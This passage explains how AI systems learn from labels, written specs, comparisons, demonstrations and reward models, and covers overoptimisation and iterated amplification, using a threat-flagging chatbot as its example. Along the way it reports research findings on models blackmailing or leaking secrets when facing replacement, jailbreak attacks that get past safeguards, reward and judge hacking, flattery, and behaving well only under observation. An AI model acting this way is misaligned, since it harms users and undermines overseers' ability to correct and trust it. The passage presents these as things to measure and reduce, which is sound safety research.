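If two rules fit all the labels equally well, the labels don't change the odds between them, so the documents decide. Suppose the company trains one copy of its model on articles explaining that threats make people afraid to leave home. It trains another copy on articles explaining that bad language drives away advertisers. It then fine-tunes both on the same 300 messages, in which every threat contains a swear word. If the documents work as intended, the first copy should flag "I know where your sister parks" and the second "Damn, that was a great show". (This is a prediction that developers would have to test.)

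Researchers call one version of this approach model spec midtraining, after the model spec, a document that sets out the behaviour a developer wants. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research shows training on documents that explain the reasons for a spec can improve behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

Some of that evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to cover blackmail. (These rates are for the blackmail test alone, so they aren't comparable with the averages in the table.) In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.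 But the models had learned the content of the documents without fully applying it to themselves, as they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

The effect was less lasting in an experiment outside Anthropic. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports, that linked concern for animals with good results, and another on questions with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test about animal welfare, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%. However, the first copy had trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million against 0.19 million), so the difference may be due to the quantity of training data rather than its format. After further fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated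 examples, the first copy's advantage had disappeared.

The two teams used different models, amounts of data and kinds of later training, so their results don't directly conflict. A developer that explains its rules in midtraining should repeat its tests after the last stage of training, because the effect may have worn off.

### Are reasons better than detailed rules?

In *SIGMA*, a person supplies only a model spec and a short list of subjects and possible failures, and the model produces its own examples. Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers also began with written positions. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and proceeded as follows:

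1. The model invents 935 scenarios in which an AI could behave well or badly.
2. For each scenario, it writes pairs of tasks that differ in one important fact, such as whether the AI has permission to act, along with a checklist for judging the answers.
3. It checks whether its tasks are consistent with the spec and difficult enough, and revises them if not.
4. With the spec in view, it writes 16 answers to each task. It picks the one that best meets the checklist from those that follow the whole spec, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the chosen answers.

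The pairs serve the same purpose as "I'll break your damn legs" and "I'll break your damn record". The table shows how the results depended on the number of pairs per scenario. The first test puts a model that is about to be replaced in charge of a company's email, and measures how often it blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets someone die. The second test measures how far the model carries out harmful requests that involve using software tools.

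| Pairs per scenario | Bad actions when facing replacement | Harmful requests carried out (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.1% | 22.6 |
| 1 | 9.8% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 16.3 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 15.9 |
| 8 | 3.8% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the first pair, and going from two pairs to eight made little difference. The company might likewise gain more from labelling a new kind of message than another of a kind it has already covered. But every set covered all 935 scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show how many scenarios the model needed.

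Zhang and colleagues also varied the text of the spec. Explaining the values behind each principle worked about as well as dividing each principle into more specific rules, and both reduced bad behaviour more than giving only the principles' titles. A spec that covered only safety reduced bad behaviour the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks that use tools fell from 76.6 to 66.8.

When the researchers switched off the trained model's written reasoning, bad actions in the replacement test rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. A model that can't reason before it acts may benefit much less from the same spec.

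Weaker models can do badly with detailed rules. Jin and colleagues gave three open models either a long list of safety rules or a short instruction with examples. They then used an automated attack that rephrases harmful requests to get past their safeguards. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | No added text | Detailed rules | Short rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
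| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |

Either kind of text made the attack more successful against both LLaMA models. Only Deepthought-8B, which reasons before it answers, became safer. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of harms draws a model's attention to those harms and away from any the list omits. Detailed rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests, perhaps because the models reacted to single words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

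The cases did somewhat better than the detailed rules for every model, and again when the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on 500 examples of reasoning about harmful requests. Reasoning from cases reduced the attack's success rate against LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to 30.5%, compared with 38.0% for reasoning from detailed rules. For Deepthought-8B, the rates were nearly the same, at 78.6% and 79.9%. The version with cases also had much shorter rules, which may explain some of its advantage. All three models are far weaker than current ones, which may handle long policies better.

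### Searching for a text that explains the labels

People can't always write the rule themselves, because they may not know it or it may depend on more data than anyone can read. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a proposal by Paul Christiano in which a program searches for a text that helps people to predict the labels. People then use that text to label new cases.

The post's example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The people labelling new photographs don't know the breeds. A network may learn either "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" or "a husky is a picture with a white lower half", because both predict the labels. Most people would find the first description far more plausible, even if they had never seen a husky, and the method uses that judgement to choose between the descriptions.

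Write *z* for a candidate text, xᵢ for a labelled case and yᵢ for its label. The program looks for the text with the highest score:

score(z) = log P_H(z) + log P_H(y₁ | x₁, z) + … + log P_H(yₙ | xₙ, z)

Here P_H(z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the labels, and P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how likely they think a label is if the text is correct. People couldn't judge every combination, so the program trains models to imitate both kinds of judgement. People then apply the highest-scoring text to a sample of the unlabelled cases, and a final model learns from their answers. That sample comes from the cases the model will classify, so this step involves no distribution shift.

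The company could use this method to choose between "flag messages that express an intention to harm someone" and "flag messages that contain a swear word". Suppose that both texts lead people to give each of the 300 labels a probability of 0.95. The labels then contribute 300 × log 0.95 = −15.4 to each score. If people give the first text a plausibility of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 100,000, the total scores are −22.3 and −26.9, so the company would choose the first text because its score is higher.

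The method doesn't protect the company against consistent mistakes in the labels. Suppose the experts mistakenly labelled 15 of the 300 messages harmless because they contained "haha". With the first text, people would give each of those labels a probability of only 0.05, and the total would fall to −66.5. A text that adds "unless the message contains 'haha'" would be chosen unless people found it about 10 billion billion times less plausible than the first. But the exception would then be in writing, where someone could notice it and cross it out. It would be much harder to find in the weights of a fitted classifier.

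Christiano's proposal is meant for harder problems than this one. In those problems, a system has learned things from its data that people don't know. If people can label only the questions they already understand, training may produce a human simulator, which answers as a person would. A text that conveyed what the system had learned would let people judge the other questions too.

It isn't clear that such a text could exist. Recognising a dog's breed from a description is harder than learning it from pictures, and a written account of everything an image model has learned would be extremely long. Searching through long texts is also difficult, because a program can't improve them in small steps the way it improves a network's weights. One alternative is to replace the text with a neural network whose parts carry written notes, such as "this part detects pointed ears". But the notes could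 be wrong. A part that detects snow might carry the note "husky" and still predict every label in the original photographs, so to catch the error, people would have to notice that its connections to the rest of the network make no sense for a dog.

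## How do labels compare with demonstrations, preferences and reward functions?

Besides giving the chatbot written rules, the messaging company can teach it by having experts label replies as good or bad, write good replies themselves (demonstrations), or say which of two replies is better (preference comparisons). An engineer can also write a reward function, a program that gives every possible reply a score.

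| Signal | What a person must be able to do | What one item conveys | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | Recognise a good answer | At most 1 bit | Several rules fit the same labels |
| Comparison | Tell which of two answers is better | At most 1 bit | Both answers may be bad, or the winner may only look better |
| Demonstration | Produce a good answer | Often hundreds of bits | The system also copies unintended style |
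| Reward function | Say in advance what makes any answer good | A score for every case | The system finds high-scoring cases that nobody wanted |

A yes-or-no answer conveys a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. When 0.017% of messages are threats, the label on a random message conveys about 0.0024 bits on average, so 400 random labels convey less than one bit in total. Comparisons can come closer to a full bit each, because an engineer can pair replies of similar quality.

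If a pretrained model gives each word of an expert's reply a probability of about 1 in 8, each word conveys 3 bits and a 200-word reply 600. Most of those bits concern wording, though. If the expert opens every reply with "Thanks for getting in touch", the chatbot learns the greeting along with the advice. (LIMA's developers used this effect deliberately to give their model a consistent style.)

A reward function covers every case but is hard to write correctly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt and could earn full reward by closing its eyes.

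### One formula for every signal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all these signals as evidence about an unknown reward *r*, which represents what a person wants. Whatever the person does counts as choosing an option *c* from a set of options *C*, and people are more likely to choose options with a higher reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C]

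The number β measures how reliably people choose the best option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never choose a worse one. For a comparison, the set *C* contains two options, and for a demonstration it contains everything the person could have done. Switching a robot off is also a choice, between stopping it and letting it carry on, so the robot can infer that it was about to do something bad. Some choices, such as a spoken instruction, have no reward of their own, so the formula uses the reward of the behaviour they refer to.

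The learner then uses this probability to update its beliefs about the reward with Bayes' rule.

The company can treat a label as a choice between flagging a message and passing it. Say there are two candidate goals, "flag intentions to harm" and "flag swearing", each with a probability of 50%. The right action under a goal has a reward of 1, the wrong action has a reward of 0, and β is 2. An expert then labels "Damn, that was a great show" as "no threat":

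- If the goal is to flag intentions to harm, the probability of this label is e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88.
- If the goal is to flag swearing, it is 1 / (e² + 1) = 0.12.

This one label raises the probability of the first goal from 50% to 88%. Labelling "I'll break your damn legs" a threat would have left it at 50%, because that label is equally likely under both goals.

A demonstration can provide stronger evidence than a preference. For the chatbot, the two candidate goals might be "answer the question" and "sound polite". Out of 1,000 possible replies, 10 answer the question and 500 sound polite. If an expert prefers a blunt answer to a polite reply that doesn't answer, the odds in favour of "answer the question" rise by a factor of 7.4. If she writes the blunt answer herself, they rise by a factor of 29, because she could have written any of 500 polite replies instead.

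Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a robot that has to cross a room containing a rug. When a person compares two routes that both reach the destination, the robot may learn to avoid the rug but learns nothing about the destination. A demonstration also shows that the destination matters, since the person could have gone elsewhere.

With a demonstration, the learner has to guess which options the person was choosing between. If experts demonstrate how to write replies and company policy allows only formal ones, a learner that assumes the experts could have written anything will conclude that they value formality.

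The company can combine labels, comparisons and demonstrations by multiplying the probabilities they give each candidate goal, provided the signals are independent once the goal is known. The exact calculation is often too large to carry out, so researchers approximate it or look for the single most likely reward.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

It is easy to recognise a backflip by a one-legged robot, but hard to demonstrate one or write a reward function for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Others had already trained systems on comparisons, but mostly in simpler settings. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots. Three processes run at once:

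1. The robot acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward that a second network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls them equal.
3. The training program fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The reward model predicts the person's choice from the total reward it gives each clip:

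P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) / [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

This is the formula for reward-rational choice with two options and β = 1. If the reward model gives one clip 2 points and the other 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so comparisons can't show whether either option is good. If the company wants its chatbot to send only acceptable replies, it also needs some labels to decide where "acceptable" begins.

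Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons led to nearly the same performance as training on the true reward function. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons per game.

The 900 comparisons conveyed little more than 900 bits, even allowing for ties. That was enough because the robot learned to move by practising, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of that practice. The rest of the practice served much the same purpose as a classifier's unlabelled pool.

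The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early play and had captured only part of the goal.

### Adapting a judge with up to 130 examples

A pretrained language model can already judge text to some extent, so it may need only a few examples to learn a new standard. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses at most 130 labelled examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method shows the model each example with its correct verdict and averages the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. It then searches for the heads whose averages are most useful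 for judging. To score a new answer, it inserts those averages into the chosen heads, prompts the model to say whether the answer meets the standard, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

The researchers tested this on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is better. With their method, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the better answer 77.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% without examples and 74.6% with eight examples in the prompt. Some of the gain over the prompt may come from using more examples. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 87.6%. On the hardest chat questions, Qwen scored 57.1% with the method, slightly below its 58.6% without examples.

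The method did better at correcting known biases. The researchers made wrong answers longer, turned them into lists or gave them a more positive tone, since judges tend to overrate answers with these features. They provided 80 examples of each bias and tested the model on 920 more. They report that the method beat GPT-4o on this test. Like the balanced set of messages with and without swearing, this helps only with a bias that someone has already noticed.

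### Why training against a judge is riskier than filtering with it

Suppose the company's judge is mostly accurate, but one in every 1,000 replies the chatbot writes is a bad one that the judge gives a top score. If the company uses the judge as a filter, about one reply in 1,000 is bad and gets through. If the chatbot instead writes 1,000 replies to each question and the company sends the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 is an overrated bad reply, which the customer may well receive.

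Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the chatbot may come to routinely write replies that the judge overrates. The training itself moves the chatbot's replies away from the labelled set, and because of this distribution shift, the judge's score on held-out examples no longer applies. Using a filter doesn't in itself push messages towards the judge's mistakes, although people who send threats may still learn to evade it.

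Measuring this effect with people would take many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels it produced, optimised a language model against those smaller models, and tracked the scores from both. As optimisation continued, the original reward model's score, which they treated as the true score, first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

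They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing *d* for the square root of that divergence, they found that two formulas fit the true score:

choosing the best of n answers: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

α reflects the initial improvement and β reflects how quickly it wears off. This β is unrelated to the one in reward-rational choice, and α and β take different values for each method. For the best of *n* answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 16 answers improves the true score by 0.99, the best of 1,000 by 1.25 and the best of 60,000 by only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions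 up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than choosing among its answers did. But at the same score from the judge, their true scores were fairly similar, and reinforcement learning's eventually peaked higher.

Larger judges and more comparisons led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Activation Reward Models needed far fewer examples, perhaps because they adapt a newer model to a specific standard, whereas these judges had to learn preferences about a wide range of requests.

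Some of the gap between the two scores comes from plain luck. If a judge's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, the replies with the highest scores will tend to be lucky ones:

expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than the average reply. With noise this simple, a higher score still means a better reply on average, so noise alone can't explain why the true score eventually fell. The judges must also have made more harmful kinds of mistakes.

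### How much optimisation can a judge withstand?

Newer research relates the safe amount of optimisation to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true improvement in a simplified model:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ measures how much possible answers vary in quality, *K* is the maximum allowed divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms in braces sets the limit. Once the term with *M* is the smaller one, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies raising *K* by only about 2.3.

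Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The best true improvement grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This value is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. The pattern held even when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. They chose or reweighted answers that a model had already written, so they have yet to test the formula on models trained against a judge. They also have yet to test it with human preferences.

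Some methods train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimise, in a way that fits the formula for reinforcement learning.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within one family of models, weaker judges were exploited sooner during training. A system also tends to exploit a flaw sooner when it comes across it more often. For *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built a judge to accept every maths answer that lacked a box around the final result. One model began exploiting this at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which the researchers hadn't seeded with such answers, produced only five among 76,800 and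 never exploited the flaw. A judge that seems safe with one model may therefore fail with another.

With a small labelled set, engineers also risk overfitting the judge itself. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), engineers tuned a judge's prompt on a subset of 15 directories, where it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 code repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time. The program optimising another system against the judge also found that stock phrases full of terms the judge rewarded raised the score without adding meaning.

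Collecting new human feedback during training helps, as the Pong example suggests. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the judge on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. If the company can afford 300 expert judgements of its chatbot's replies, it should spread them over the training run. It should use some of them on the replies the judge currently scores highest, because the judge's most harmful mistakes will be among those.

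### Scoring only some attempts

Each judgement can take a lot of time, for example if an expert has to read a long conversation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes semi-supervised reinforcement learning for such cases. The agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts, or episodes, but is still meant to do well on all of them. It would learn very slowly if it ignored the unscored episodes, so the aim is to use them to learn almost as fast as if people had scored every episode.

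One approach is for the system to learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and when to trust them. A cleaning robot's true reward might come from a detailed inspection by a person. The robot could learn that asking "Is the room clean?" usually predicts the result, and that checking for visible dirt is an easier substitute. It could then rely on these signals most of the time. If the robot hid the mess under a rug, the person might still say the room was clean, but would find the mess during an occasional inspection and give a low reward.

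An expert at the company could likewise read and score one conversation in every 100, while customers rate all of them. The training program might learn that a high customer rating usually means a useful reply, except when the chatbot has flattered the customer. The expert should choose conversations in a way the chatbot can't detect, or training could produce a chatbot that behaves well only when the expert is reading. A learned judge still estimates the rewards for the other 99 conversations, so overoptimisation remains possible, but the expert's new scores can help correct it.

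*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests testing the idea first on simple control tasks, with rewards given in a random 10% of episodes. Finn et al. (2017), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related problem in which the reward was available in some settings but not in others. Their method treated the agent's own behaviour in the settings with rewards as demonstrations, and used them to infer the goal in the settings without rewards. Using experience from those settings helped the agent generalise, and the method worked better than fitting a reward model directly to the available rewards.

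### Teaching by breaking questions into parts

Some questions are too large for an expert to answer even once. Nobody could read all 10 million messages to decide whether a group of customers is running a campaign of harassment. But an expert could ask which people the group has contacted, whether each conversation contains threats, and whether the threats have the same targets. She could divide these questions again until each one covered only a few messages.

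Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a training method based on this, called iterated amplification. It uses two models, an answerer and an imitator, and repeats four steps:

1. The expert divides a question into smaller ones, gets answers to them from the answerer, and combines these into a full answer.
2. The imitator learns from these records how the expert divides questions and combines answers.
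3. The imitator takes the expert's place and, with the answerer's help, answers many more questions.
4. The answerer learns to give those full answers directly, without dividing the questions.

The answerer is useless at first, so the expert can only answer questions simple enough to answer alone. Once the answerer has learned to answer those, the expert can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the answerer then learns to answer too. The method doesn't need a label for any large question. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) lists two assumptions: people can identify the smaller parts of a task, and they can do very small instances of it themselves.

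The researchers tested amplification on five artificial tasks. One task was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 64 times. A question about 64 shuffles can become two questions about 32, and so on down to a single shuffle. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples to learn the tasks. Amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to divide questions, though it took somewhat more training and about twice the computation per question.

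These experiments used a simple algorithm to divide the questions, so they don't show whether people could divide up real tasks. Mistakes could also build up: if an answer depends on 64 smaller ones, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is only a 53% chance that all of them are right. Dividing a question can also hide how its parts are connected. "I know where your sister parks" and "It would be a shame if something happened to her" might reach the recipient a week apart, and a model that judged each message separately could miss the threat.
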